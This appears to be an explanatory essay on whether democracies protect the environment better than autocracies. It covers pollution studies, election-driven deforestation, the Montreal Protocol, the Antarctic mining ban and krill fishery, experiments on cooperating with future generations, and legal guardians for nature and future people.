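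Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, give reasons to think the typical voter wants more environmental protection than the typical member of a ruling elite. Elites can move away from pollution more easily, and they lose more when the state spends its money on the public. A free press also tells voters about risks they can't see, although officials near weapons plants hid such risks in both the Soviet Union and the United States.

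### City air and climate promises

Sulphur dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal and oil, irritates the lungs and does much of its harm near the chimney. In *Effects of political institutions on air quality*, Bernauer and Koubi (2009) studied its concentration in 107 cities in 42 countries from 1971 to 1996. They found lower concentrations in more democratic countries, as selectorate theory predicts for a pollutant that voters breathe.

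Results for gases that spread around the world are less favourable to democracies. Congleton (1992), in *Political Institutions and Pollution Control*, concluded that a country's political system affects its environmental rules more than its natural resources do. Yet Bättig and Bernauer report that democracies in his sample of 118 countries emitted more methane per head in 1989, and more of the CFCs that damage the ozone layer.

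Bättig and Bernauer themselves compared what 185 countries promised on climate change with what they emitted between 1990 and 2004. They scored each country's commitment by how quickly it ratified the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, and by whether it filed its reports and paid its contributions on time. Their estimates imply the following differences between a country with China's democracy score and an otherwise similar one with Canada's:

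| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 where higher is better | Difference in the more democratic country |
|---|---|
| Treaty commitments | +19 |
| Emissions per head | +6 |
| Trend in emissions per head | +1.5 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Emissions and their trend, relative to income | −14 |

The last result is doubtful, because it depends heavily on a few large producers of oil, gas and coal. But the table contains little evidence that democracies had done much to cut emissions by 2004. Ratifying a treaty is easy, and Kyoto set no emission limits for poorer countries, so the commitment score measures diplomacy more than sacrifice. The gap between promises and results was widest in rich democracies. Emissions from transport also appeared to grow faster in democracies, perhaps because voters resent limits on driving.

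Emissions are also an imperfect measure of policy. North Korea's emissions per head fell by 4.6 percent a year over the period, much faster than Germany's or Britain's, largely because its economy collapsed after Soviet aid ended.

### Corruption

A pollution law achieves little if inspectors take bribes. Povitkina (2018), in *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change*, compared carbon dioxide emissions per head in 144 countries from 1970 to 2011. She scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and for freedom from corruption, and allowed for income, oil production and several other differences.

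Her estimates imply that in a country with the best possible corruption score, each extra point on the democracy scale is associated with about 16 percent lower emissions. At a score of 6, roughly Slovakia's, the difference is 6 or 7 percent. In more corrupt countries, which made up about two-thirds of the sample, democracies did no better than autocracies. Brazil, for example, has protected its forests by law since 1993, but local officials have often taken bribes to let loggers in.

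Less corruption made no difference to emissions in autocracies. An honest civil service carries out the leader's orders, which may not include cutting emissions. *The Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes*, which covers 108 countries between 1990 and 2021, links higher emissions to oil and gas income, which leaders can use to stay in power. It argues that this happens less where other institutions can restrain the leader.

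Corruption's harm to the environment is better established than democracy's benefit. In *The Impact of Corruption on Climate Change Mitigation*, Sundström, Harring and colleagues (2024) reviewed 200 studies and concluded that corruption increases emissions and deforestation.

### Why the statistics disagree

Two studies of carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 reached opposite conclusions. Manus Midlarsky compared 98 countries and found that the more democratic ones emitted more per head, while Nils Petter Gleditsch and Bjørn Otto Sverdrup compared 108 and found that the more democratic ones emitted less.

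Income is one reason such comparisons are hard. Democracies tend to be richer, and richer countries burn more fuel but can also better afford to control pollution. Researchers therefore compare countries with similar incomes. But if democracy itself makes countries richer, this method leaves out the emissions caused by the extra income. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20 percent in the long run. On Povitkina's figures, that much extra income would raise emissions by between 8 and 23 percent.

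Countries also differ in many ways that researchers can't measure, so it helps to look at what happens when one country's political system changes. *Environmental Challenges and Political Regime Transition* followed 153 countries from 1970 to 2015. After accounting for economic changes, carbon dioxide emissions fell in the post-communist countries that became democracies and rose in those where new autocrats consolidated power. Many of the new democracies were also joining the European Union, whose environmental rules may explain part of the fall.

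Moves away from democracy have had no clear effect on emissions or climate policy so far. *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy* (Bernauer and Böhmelt, 2025) covers 160 countries between 1991 and 2022. After a marked decline in democracy, emissions per head were about half a percent higher than would otherwise be expected, which is within the margin of error. Governments also kept adopting climate policies at about the usual rate. But power stations last for decades, so emissions may respond slowly, and the study did not count policies that governments repealed or stopped enforcing.

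A country can also lower its recorded emissions by importing steel that it used to make. *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies* (Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger, 2025) covers 161 countries from 1990 to 2015 and finds that democracies shifted more emissions abroad in this way. Among the more democratic countries, those that shifted a lot emitted about 1.75 tonnes per head less at home than those that shifted little. Among the less democratic countries, the gap was about 0.75 tonnes.

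Some of democracies' apparent advantage in greenhouse gas emissions comes from having goods made abroad, though strict rules may not have driven the factories out. This criticism applies less to city air, because when a steelworks closes in Berlin, residents breathe less smoke, even if people in another country may breathe more.

### Elections and forests

In the river example, the leader treats all 1,000 supporters alike. Suppose instead that 950 of them will vote for her whatever she does and the other 50 are undecided. If she spends the whole budget on the 50, they get 2 each, which they prefer to the clean-up. In a close election, a leader who needs many votes may therefore favour a small group over the clean-up, as a leader who needs few supporters would.

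Leaders find it convenient to give these voters public forest because it costs the treasury nothing and the farmers or loggers who receive it know which leader to credit. The benefits of keeping the forest, such as fewer floods, are spread over many people and many years, and a leader who loses office gets no credit for them.

The political scientist Luke Sanford tested this idea worldwide in *Democratization, Elections, and Public Goods* (2023), using satellite maps of forest cover and the results of more than 1,000 national elections between 1982 and 2016. An earlier draft, Sanford (2018), explains the method with older data and 523 elections. He divided the land into squares up to 55 kilometres across and compared each square's forest loss in election years with its own average. He also allowed for worldwide changes in each year, such as timber prices, and for population and income growth.

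| Extra forest loss per year, in percentage points of forest cover | 2018 draft | 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Under democracy, compared with the same country under autocracy | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| In a year with a close election, compared with a year without one | 0.06 | more than 1 |
| For each 10-point fall in the winner's margin | 0.04 | 0.7 |

The results are in the same direction in both versions, but the published figures are at least five times as large. They are also hard to believe, because a loss of 0.8 points a year would come to 16 points after 20 years, yet Poland and South Korea have been democracies for longer than that and their forest area has changed little.

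Elections can contribute to deforestation, as they did in Kenya's Mau forest. The country held its first competitive multiparty election in 1992, and President Daniel arap Moi's government gave protected forest to voters it wanted to win over. According to Sanford, farms replaced most of the reserve in Nakuru county, where the vote was close. Most of the forest survived in Narok, which reliably voted for the opposition, and in Bomet, which reliably voted for Moi's party.

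Local elections provide better evidence because they allow comparisons within the same country. Sanford cites Sharon Pailler's finding that Brazilian municipalities lost forest 8 to 10 percent faster in election years when the mayor was running again. In *Palm oil and the politics of deforestation in Indonesia* (2020), Cisneros, Kis-Katos and Nuryartono found substantial increases in forest loss and fires around mayoral elections between 2001 and 2016. Indonesian districts voted in different years for reasons that had little to do with forests, so a nationwide change in palm oil prices is unlikely to explain the pattern.

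*The role of elections as drivers of tropical deforestation* covers 55 tropical countries from 2001 to 2018. Forest loss was lower in years with uncompetitive elections than in years with competitive ones. However, Mongabay's *Do elections spur deforestation* (2023) reports that the researchers were surprised to find high losses in years without elections too. A close race may therefore matter more than the election date, or countries with close races may differ in other ways.

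Elections can also help forests by replacing the government. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by about 80 percent between 2004 and 2012 under elected presidents, rose under Jair Bolsonaro, and fell again after he lost the 2022 election. There is good evidence that competition for office can deplete a shared resource, but it doesn't follow that a country without elections would keep more of its forest.

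### The case for environmental authoritarianism

Some writers think democracies are too slow and short-sighted to deal with environmental problems. Robert Heilbroner and William Ophuls made versions of this argument in the 1970s. In *The Coming of Environmental Authoritarianism* (2010), Mark Beeson suggested that governments might eventually have to forbid unsustainable behaviour. An autocrat doesn't have to win an election before the benefits of a costly policy arrive, and can overrule factory owners and drivers who object.

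China's campaign against smog is the strongest example of an autocracy protecting the environment. In 2013 the government ordered the region around Beijing to cut its fine particles, which lodge deep in the lungs, by a quarter within four years. Officials closed coal boilers, made power stations fit better filters and restricted cars. Beijing's official yearly average fell from 89.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 30.5 in 2024, though the World Health Organization recommends no more than 5. University of Chicago researchers estimate from satellite data that particle pollution across China fell by about 41 percent between 2013 and 2022. India, a democracy but a much poorer country, now has dirtier air than China.

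Democracies have cleaned up their air too. Britain passed its Clean Air Act in 1956, after a London smog killed thousands, and the United States passed a much stronger law in 1970. China moved faster, but it could buy equipment that others had already developed.

Public pressure also helped to start the Chinese campaign. From 2008 the American embassy in Beijing published its own air quality readings, which were often much worse than officials described, and by 2011 many residents were demanding better data. The government tolerated only some of this pressure. In 2015 censors removed *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog by the journalist Chai Jing, after it had received more than 100 million views.

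Senior officials live in Beijing and breathe its air, so they had a reason to act even without voters. In the river example, even ten supporters will each give up a payment of 10 if the clean-up is worth more than 10 to them. An autocracy may therefore deal well with pollution that reaches the people in charge, but the campaign is weaker evidence of how it treats everyone else.

In the winter of 2017, officials in Hebei, the province surrounding Beijing, removed villagers' coal stoves before enough gas was available, and some homes and schools went without heating until the government allowed coal again. Local officials had also been falsifying pollution readings. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that when the central government automated the monitoring stations, reported levels of larger particles rose by about 35 percent. The central government could fix this because it wanted accurate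 figures, but if an autocrat doesn't want them, there is no free press to publish them.

The power that lets an autocratic government impose filters on every power station also lets it do great harm. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government ordered a rapid increase in steel production, and people across China cut down forests to fuel backyard furnaces. The public in an autocracy has no regular way to remove a government that orders such a campaign.

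China's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about a fifth in the decade after 2013, while its smog cleared. Filters remove particles and sulphur from a power station's smoke but leave the carbon dioxide, which harms people in Beijing no more than people elsewhere. China has made solar panels much cheaper worldwide, partly because its government backed the industry for years, although it had commercial reasons to do so. Neither a party leadership nor an electorate has to answer to foreigners or future people, unless a law or treaty appoints someone to represent them.

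## How rival states agreed to protect the ozone layer and Antarctica

In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1991 they agreed to ban mining in Antarctica. Many of those who benefit are people not yet born or animals, who had no vote on either treaty. Both agreements need explaining if those without a vote usually lose when powerful rivals share a resource.

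### Who spoke for the ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift upwards and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions don't use it up. Some CFCs last for a century or more, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

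Americans used nearly half of the world's CFCs. They cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half soon after the warning, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007). In 1978 the government banned CFCs in most sprays, which cost consumers little. Most European governments settled for voluntary codes. Their voters were less worried, and CFC makers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries stood to lose exports.

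The scientists could not make anyone act on their evidence, but the United Nations Environment Programme could bring governments together. Its director, the Egyptian biologist Mostafa Tolba, organised treaty talks and pressed the main delegations in private, though he had no vote and little money to offer. The first result, the Vienna Convention of 1985, set no limits on CFCs.

American environmental groups had more leverage because they could sue. A 1977 law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate anything likely to damage the ozone layer. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued to make the agency use this power, and the settlement required the EPA to decide by 1987 whether to do so. American CFC makers now faced possible national rules that would not bind their European competitors, and in 1986 they announced their support for international limits.

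DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had told the Senate that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative". Sunstein thinks it changed its position partly to protect its reputation and partly because it expected to profit from selling substitutes. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely, and revived it when they looked likely again. European officials nevertheless suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

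In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public. When governments met in Montreal in September 1987, researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. The United States had proposed a 95 percent cut in CFCs and the Europeans a freeze. The governments agreed on a 50 percent cut by 1998.

### Why the United States would have gained by acting alone

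Before Montreal, officials in Washington disagreed about whether a large cut was worth the cost. A study by President Reagan's economic advisers helped to settle the argument, and the EPA's own estimates pointed the same way:

| EPA estimate | No controls | Controls in the United States only | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States (billion 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
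| Cost to the United States (billion 1985 dollars) | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

In the lake example in the first section, each factory cuts its discharge only as far as its own share of the damage justifies. Sunstein argues that America's own share of the ozone damage was large enough to justify the whole cut. The EPA estimated the benefit of acting alone at about 65 times the cost, so the benefit would have exceeded the cost even if the EPA had overstated it sixtyfold.

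If the United States had acted alone, it would only have delayed the damage, because growing CFC use in other countries would have destroyed almost as much ozone by 2100 as if it had done nothing. The $1,373 billion benefit is the value of the illness that Americans would have avoided in the meantime. A treaty raised the benefit to $3,575 billion at no extra cost to the United States, so it had a strong reason to persuade other countries to join.

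The EPA counted skin cancer deaths up to 2165, so many of the Americans in these estimates had not yet been born. The analysts chose a low discount rate, which gave future Americans considerable weight. A high rate would have made deaths in the distant future count for almost nothing. The analysts left out people in other countries, who benefited anyway because the same ozone layer protects them.

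Sunstein's argument explains why the United States supported the treaty better than it explains the timing. If the benefits of acting alone far exceeded the costs, the government should have restricted all uses of CFCs without waiting for other countries. But after the aerosol ban, American companies kept increasing their use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics, and the government considered a wider cut only after a lawsuit and an alarming discovery. Sunstein also acknowledges that the EPA may have had an interest in making the treaty look good, though no systematic study at the time found that the treaty would hurt the United States.

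### How the treaty persuaded other countries to join

India and China had less reason to join. Countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had used more than 90 percent of the CFCs, and poorer countries wanted refrigerators too. Skin cancer from ozone loss also mainly threatens light-skinned people. If India and China had stayed out, CFC factories could have moved there.

The protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years before they had to make cuts, and it banned its members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that stayed out. In 1990 the richer members also agreed to pay poorer members' extra costs of giving up CFCs. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the treaty needed both the payments, which ensured that poor countries lost nothing by joining, and the trade ban,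 which penalized them for staying out.

Suppose giving up CFCs would leave a country worse off by 8 units, after counting its own health benefits. It could trade CFC goods with 100 other countries, and trade with each is worth 0.2 units. If it joins the treaty, it loses this trade with every non-member, and if it stays out, it loses this trade with every member. It is better off joining only if more than 70 others have joined. If the members pay it 8 units to cover its costs, it is better off joining once more than 50 have.

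In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (1999) compares this kind of choice to a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others do. Such a treaty could fail if few countries join, because the rest are then better off outside. The ozone treaty started with an advantage because the United States and several other rich countries wanted deep cuts for their own reasons. Sunstein's account therefore helps explain why the first countries joined, and Barrett's helps explain why others followed.

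India, for example, had planned to expand its CFC production. But by 1992 its potential export market was shrinking and the Montreal Protocol's members were offering to pay for its phase-out, so it joined (Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts the decision). Barrett reports that the members never had to apply the trade ban. Governments believed the threat because members would have wanted to carry it out, to stop CFC production from moving abroad.

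Each rich country would prefer the others to make the payments. Barrett argues that the difficulty therefore shifted from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. They did pay, contributing more than $2.5 billion by 2009. By then every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. The parties to the protocol had also replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out, which Imperial Chemical Industries supported once it saw a market for substitutes.

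### The illegal CFC-11

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. The gas was once common in insulating foam, but countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Its concentration in the air was still falling, but only half as fast as before 2012. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11, but these leaks could not explain the slowdown. The researchers estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, and traced the likely source to eastern Asia.

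Eighteen Chinese foam makers then told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mostly Shandong and Hebei provinces. No one has established where the rest came from.

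China at first disputed the scale of the problem, but then inspected foam factories, destroyed illegal production equipment and prosecuted some of the people involved. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase. Researchers expect the episode to delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

The foam makers could not hide their emissions, because other countries can measure the gas in their own air. Soviet whaling fleets, by contrast, hid their illegal catch for three decades. Detecting the gas still depended on having monitoring stations downwind of the factories, and large parts of the world have none nearby. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman note that emissions of HCFC-141b, a later foam chemical, also rose between 2017 and 2021.

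The treaty's scientific panel projected in its 2022 assessment that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The World Meteorological Organization has since reported one of the smallest Antarctic ozone holes in decades, but warns that the monitoring network is shrinking.

### Setting aside the claims to Antarctica

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica by the 1940s, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. By 1958 the Soviet Union had built research stations in the sector claimed by Australia.

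The twelve countries with scientific programmes in Antarctica signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Under Article IV, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a territorial claim, and no one can make a new one. Australia could therefore still regard the staff of the Soviet stations as guests on its territory, even though the Soviet Union denied that the territory was Australian.

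The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and it lets members with voting rights inspect any station at any time. Argentina, one of the nearest countries, pressed for the ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, but disagreement over inspections on Soviet territory later kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban.

The rivals gave up very little, because Antarctica had limited military value and no known minerals worth the cost of extracting. Each superpower mainly wanted to keep the other from using the continent, and the Antarctic Treaty achieved this more cheaply than an arms race would have. Scientists also wanted to continue the cooperation begun during the international research year of 1957–58, so governments already had a shared activity to protect. The treaty's main purpose was to prevent conflict, and it left mining for later.

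### How two governments stopped the minerals convention

The oil crisis of the 1970s raised interest in Antarctic minerals. The treaty's voting members feared that a large discovery would revive the dispute over territorial claims, so they spent six years negotiating rules for mining. The convention they adopted in Wellington in June 1988 kept every area closed to mining unless all the members of a new commission agreed to open it.

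Supporters of the convention thought it was safer than having no rules. Environmental groups replied that the rules would encourage companies to look for minerals, and they campaigned to make Antarctica a "world park". Greenpeace set up a base on Ross Island in 1987 and reported on pollution from the government stations. The French ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau collected more than a million signatures against the convention. Early in 1989 an Argentine supply ship spilled diesel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled far more oil in Alaska.

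Any country with a territorial claim in Antarctica could block the convention by refusing to join it. In May 1989 Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced that Australia would not sign. France soon took the same position, and the two countries proposed a complete ban on mining.

Australia had other motives besides concern for Antarctica. Hawke's treasurer, Paul Keating, objected that the convention weakened Australia's claim and gave it no right to royalties. Hawke also faced an election within a year, and many Australians cared about the environment. But the campaigners had found governments willing to use a veto on their behalf.

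The United States, Britain and Japan had supported the convention, but it could not take effect without Australia and France. In October 1991 the treaty's voting members agreed in Madrid to ban all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban took effect in 1998, and until 2048 the voting members can change it only by unanimous agreement. After that, any of them can call a conference to review it, but they cannot end the ban unless binding rules for mining replace it.

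The ban on Antarctic mining gave animals and future people a great deal of protection without closing any mine or putting any miner out of work. Governments gave up possible future profits, but few expected them soon, because ice more than a mile thick covers most of the continent and oil was cheap in the late 1980s.

### The krill fishery

Fishing in the Southern Ocean already makes money. Companies catch krill, small shrimp-like animals that penguins, seals and whales eat, and sell them as fish feed, pet food and omega-3 supplements. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) was set up in 1982, when the Soviet krill fishery was growing. Its members, now 26 countries and the European Union, must all agree before it can adopt a rule.

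The catch limit for the main krill grounds, in the Atlantic sector, is 620,000 tonnes a year. That is about 1 percent of the krill scientists estimated were there in 2019, so the total is not obviously too high. The greater danger is that fleets will take too much from the places where animals feed. In 2009 the members agreed to spread the catch across several areas.

*China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) describes the end of a rule that spread out the krill catch. At a meeting in July 2024, many delegates thought they had a deal to combine new krill limits with a marine reserve off the Antarctic Peninsula. The deal fell apart in October. China and Russia then refused to renew the rule, so fleets can now take all 620,000 tonnes from one area.

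The krill catch rose from 125,826 tonnes in 2009 to the limit in 2025 and 2026, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026). In both years the fishery had to close in August, months early. No country has a fixed share of the catch, so companies have the same reason to race each other as the whaling fleets did before 1962.

Norway, like China and Russia, puts krill fishing first. It took 63.8 percent of the catch in the decade to 2024, compared with China's 18 percent, and in 2025 it asked to raise the limit to 1.2 million tonnes (Daily Maverick's *The krill crisis* (2026)). The other members did not agree to that, or to another Norwegian request for a larger catch in 2026.

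CCAMLR members promised in 2009 to create a network of marine reserves. They have created only two, the second in the Ross Sea in 2016. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, reports that the annual meeting that ended on October 30, 2026, produced no new reserves or krill rules for the tenth year in a row. China and Russia again blocked the Peninsula reserve, which Argentina and Chile had proposed. It would cover 456,000 square kilometres, including the waters where most krill fishing takes place.

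China proposed a reserve of its own this time, in what it calls the Cosmonauts Sea, off East Antarctica. Daily Maverick's *China proposes its own Antarctic marine protected area* (2026) gives its size as 127,000 square kilometres. The reserve would allow krill fishing for several weeks a year and expire after 20 years unless every member agreed to renew or replace it. Opponents of krill fishing say that nobody catches krill there now, so China would give up little. Campaigners still saw some progress at the meeting, and members agreed to keep negotiating over the Peninsula reserve before they meet again in 2027.

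The animals have many representatives at these meetings, since most governments support the reserves and conservation groups attend as observers. But the supporters cannot threaten opponents with anything like the ozone treaty's trade ban, and their offer of new krill limits in return for a reserve failed in 2024.

The unanimity rule also helps whoever prefers the status quo. There was no mining in Antarctica in 1989, so a veto kept it out. Krill fishing is already legal, so a veto on reserves lets it continue, though the same rule stops Norway from raising the catch limit. When a protection expires, opponents can end it without having to propose a repeal, by refusing to renew it, as China and Russia did in 2024 and as any member could do with the proposed Cosmonauts Sea reserve.

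### How much protection cost the rivals

These cases are consistent with the claim that unrepresented interests usually lose. CFCs threatened voters in the most powerful country in the world, and the chemical companies could sell the replacement. Future people and foreigners benefited from a policy that was already worthwhile for living Americans. The mining ban is a better counterexample, because most Australians and French people opposed mining even though an Antarctic oil spill would never have harmed them. They could protect the continent because their governments had a veto and they gave up little by banning mining.

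Agreement can be harder to reach when the remedy is expensive, as with climate change. Prominent studies in the 1990s estimated that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, would cost the United States more than it would gain. The Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty of that kind, although it had approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously nine years earlier. Barrett points out that Kyoto also lacked an effective penalty. Canada expected to exceed its limit by about 29 percent and faced no consequences.

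Antarctica allows a closer comparison, because krill fishing affects some of the same animals as mining would have, and many of the same governments regulate it. They banned mining before there was a mining industry in Antarctica, but they have repeatedly failed to restrict the existing krill industry. Cost is probably part of the reason, but the veto also works differently for fishing than for mining, and China has much more influence in Antarctica than it had in 1991.

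The cost of protection can change, however. Replacing CFCs cost less than either companies or the EPA had expected, partly because the prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to develop substitutes. A government that waits for a cheap remedy may therefore wait longer than necessary. Krill fishing is a harder problem, because fleets would have to leave some krill in the sea even if their customers had a good alternative to fish oil. The mining ban may also become harder to keep if someone finds an Antarctic deposit worth extracting.

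## What changes when someone speaks for the absent

The campaigners against Antarctic mining succeeded because two governments with a veto took their side. Rivers and people not yet born usually have no such ally, so some reformers would give them a proxy, a person whose job is to speak for them. A proxy is necessary only if those with a say won't show restraint on their own, and experiments suggest that their restraint depends partly on how they make decisions.

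### Voting with later groups in mind

*Cooperating with the future* (2014), by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, describes a game in which all the harm falls on outsiders. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for a new group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. Later groups can't repay earlier ones, so a selfish player takes 20.

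When people decided individually, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full, and none was full by the fourth group. In another version, each person proposed an amount and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools lasted until the game ended.

A simple calculation shows why the vote helped so much. Suppose cooperators always want 10 units and defectors always want 20. Without a vote, one defector can empty the pool, so it survives only if all five people are cooperators. If 68 percent of people are cooperators, the chance of that is about 15 percent. With a median vote, the pool survives if at least three of the five are cooperators, which raises the chance to 81 percent.

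The vote also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. The share of cooperators rose to 88 percent, which raises each group's chance of saving the pool to almost 99 percent. The increase matters because a single greedy group ruins the pool permanently. If each group had an 81 percent chance of saving it, only about 4 percent of pools would survive 15 groups. In simulations based on the players' real choices, 84 percent survived.

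The vote worked much less well when it bound only three of the five players and let the other two take what they liked. In the simulations, 1.5 percent of those pools survived 15 groups.

Players in this experiment gave up only about 50 cents by taking 10 units instead of 20. They were American online workers who could earn at most a dollar on top of a 50-cent fee. When Hauser and colleagues lowered the amount a group could safely take, voting saved fewer pools, though still far more than individual decisions had. A fishing crew asked to give up half its income might vote differently. The median vote also doesn't protect outsiders from a selfish majority. If three of the five players want 20 units, the other two must take 20 as well.

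Besides voting, a group can restrain a minority by letting its members punish one another. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) tested this in a similar game and found that it only partly protected later groups.

### A negotiator for the future

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested whether a proxy could sway a group that might otherwise choose selfishly. They gave groups of three Japanese students ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen to divide among themselves. If a group took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for every group after it.

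In some groups, one student acted as a proxy, with instructions to negotiate for the later groups. The proxy's pay still came out of the present group's money. Groups with a proxy chose the smaller sum 60 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for groups without one. The other two students also argued for the smaller sum more often than students in groups without a proxy did. The proxy helped most in groups with few generous members.

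The experiment had only 60 group decisions, in 12 chains. Each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the decisions were not independent. The students may also have taken the proxy's instructions as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Still, the difference is large for a proxy who had no veto and no money to offer. The sacrifice was again small, at about 300 yen per person, and 40 percent of the groups with a proxy refused to make it.

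### When insiders help each other at outsiders' expense

Cooperation can also harm outsiders. In *Those Outsiders*, Delaney and Jacobson (2013) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens per round. A token was worth 2 cents to a player who kept it. If the player put it in a common fund, each of the four members received 1 cent, but each of two outsiders lost 3 cents. Each contributed token therefore earned the group a net 2 cents and cost the outsiders 6.

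A selfish player would contribute nothing, and so would a player who cared equally about everyone. The harm comes mainly from players who are generous to their own group.

Without outsiders, players contributed 47 percent of their tokens. When the outsiders were people from other groups in the same room, contributions fell to 25 percent. These players knew that they might themselves be outsiders to another group, which may explain some of their restraint. When the outsiders sat in a different room and made no decisions, players contributed 43 percent, and the difference from 47 percent could easily be due to chance.

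Delaney and Jacobson also ran a version in which members took turns receiving 3 cents from each token in the fund, much as legislators take turns getting money for their own districts. Players contributed more when the member whose turn it was had been generous to them earlier. The outsiders, who had no favours to trade, made little difference to what the other members gave, even when they were in the same room.

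The American online workers treated later groups better than these students treated the people in the next room. One possible reason is that an online worker's restraint hurt nobody else in the group, whereas a student who spared the outsiders let down three teammates. Insiders who depend on one another's favours, as the Soviet and Japanese whaling industries did, may find it particularly hard to object to the harm they do together.

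People who do hold back may have motives other than sympathy. Christoph Engel and Bettina Rockenbach (2011), whose experiment Delaney and Jacobson describe, found that groups contributed less to a common project when there were bystanders, even if the project benefited the bystanders. This happened only when the group's members could end up poorer than the bystanders. The players seem to have worried about falling behind, a motive that would do little for outsiders who are already worse off.

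### Guardians for rivers and forests

In his 1972 article "Should Trees Have Standing?", the law professor Christopher Stone proposed that courts appoint guardians for parts of nature, such as rivers, as they do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. Under American law, people downstream could sue a polluter for their own losses, but nobody could sue for the river's. Stone pointed out that the people downstream might not care, might depend on the polluter for their living, or might be polluting the river too. A guardian could sue over harm to the river itself, and any damages would pay for its restoration.

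American courts have mostly rejected legal rights for nature. In 2020 a federal judge struck down a law that let residents of Toledo, Ohio, sue on behalf of Lake Erie. Ecuador's constitution, however, has given nature such rights since 2008, and anyone can ask a court to enforce them. In 2021 the country's Constitutional Court relied on those rights to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest.

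New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, as part of a settlement with the river's Māori tribes, or iwi. Their grievances included the diversion of the river's headwaters for hydroelectricity, according to the bill that created the settlement. Under the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, two guardians speak for the river, one nominated by the iwi and the other by the government.

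The guardians can take part in planning decisions and act as landowner for parts of the riverbed that the state used to own, but they have no general veto. Officials making decisions that affect the river must take its legal status into account and explain how they did so, but they still make the final choice. The act leaves existing property and water rights unchanged, so it did not by itself return the diverted water. The power company Genesis Energy appoints one of up to 17 members of the group that writes the river's strategy.

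The guardians' first tests were modest. They were the removal of some power lines and a change to the permit for a cycle bridge, the chairman of the tribal trust told the NZ Herald. The guardians also administer a $30 million fund for the river's health, the newspaper reported. The strategy took more than five years to agree, and seven years after the act, the Whanganui Chronicle reported that a full action plan was still to come.

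Ellis (2025), in *Te Awa Tupua Act honoured as world-leading law for nature*, reports that the act won an international award. One purpose of the act was to give the iwi more say over a river they had lost control of, and it has done that. But nobody appears to have established whether it has made the river healthier, and the evidence on that so far is mostly about meetings and plans.

### Commissioners for future people

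Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner in 2015. Welsh ministers appoint and fund the commissioner, who reviews how well public bodies, including the Welsh Government, look after people not yet born. A public body must give its reasons if it rejects the commissioner's recommendations, but the commissioner cannot stop it from rejecting them.

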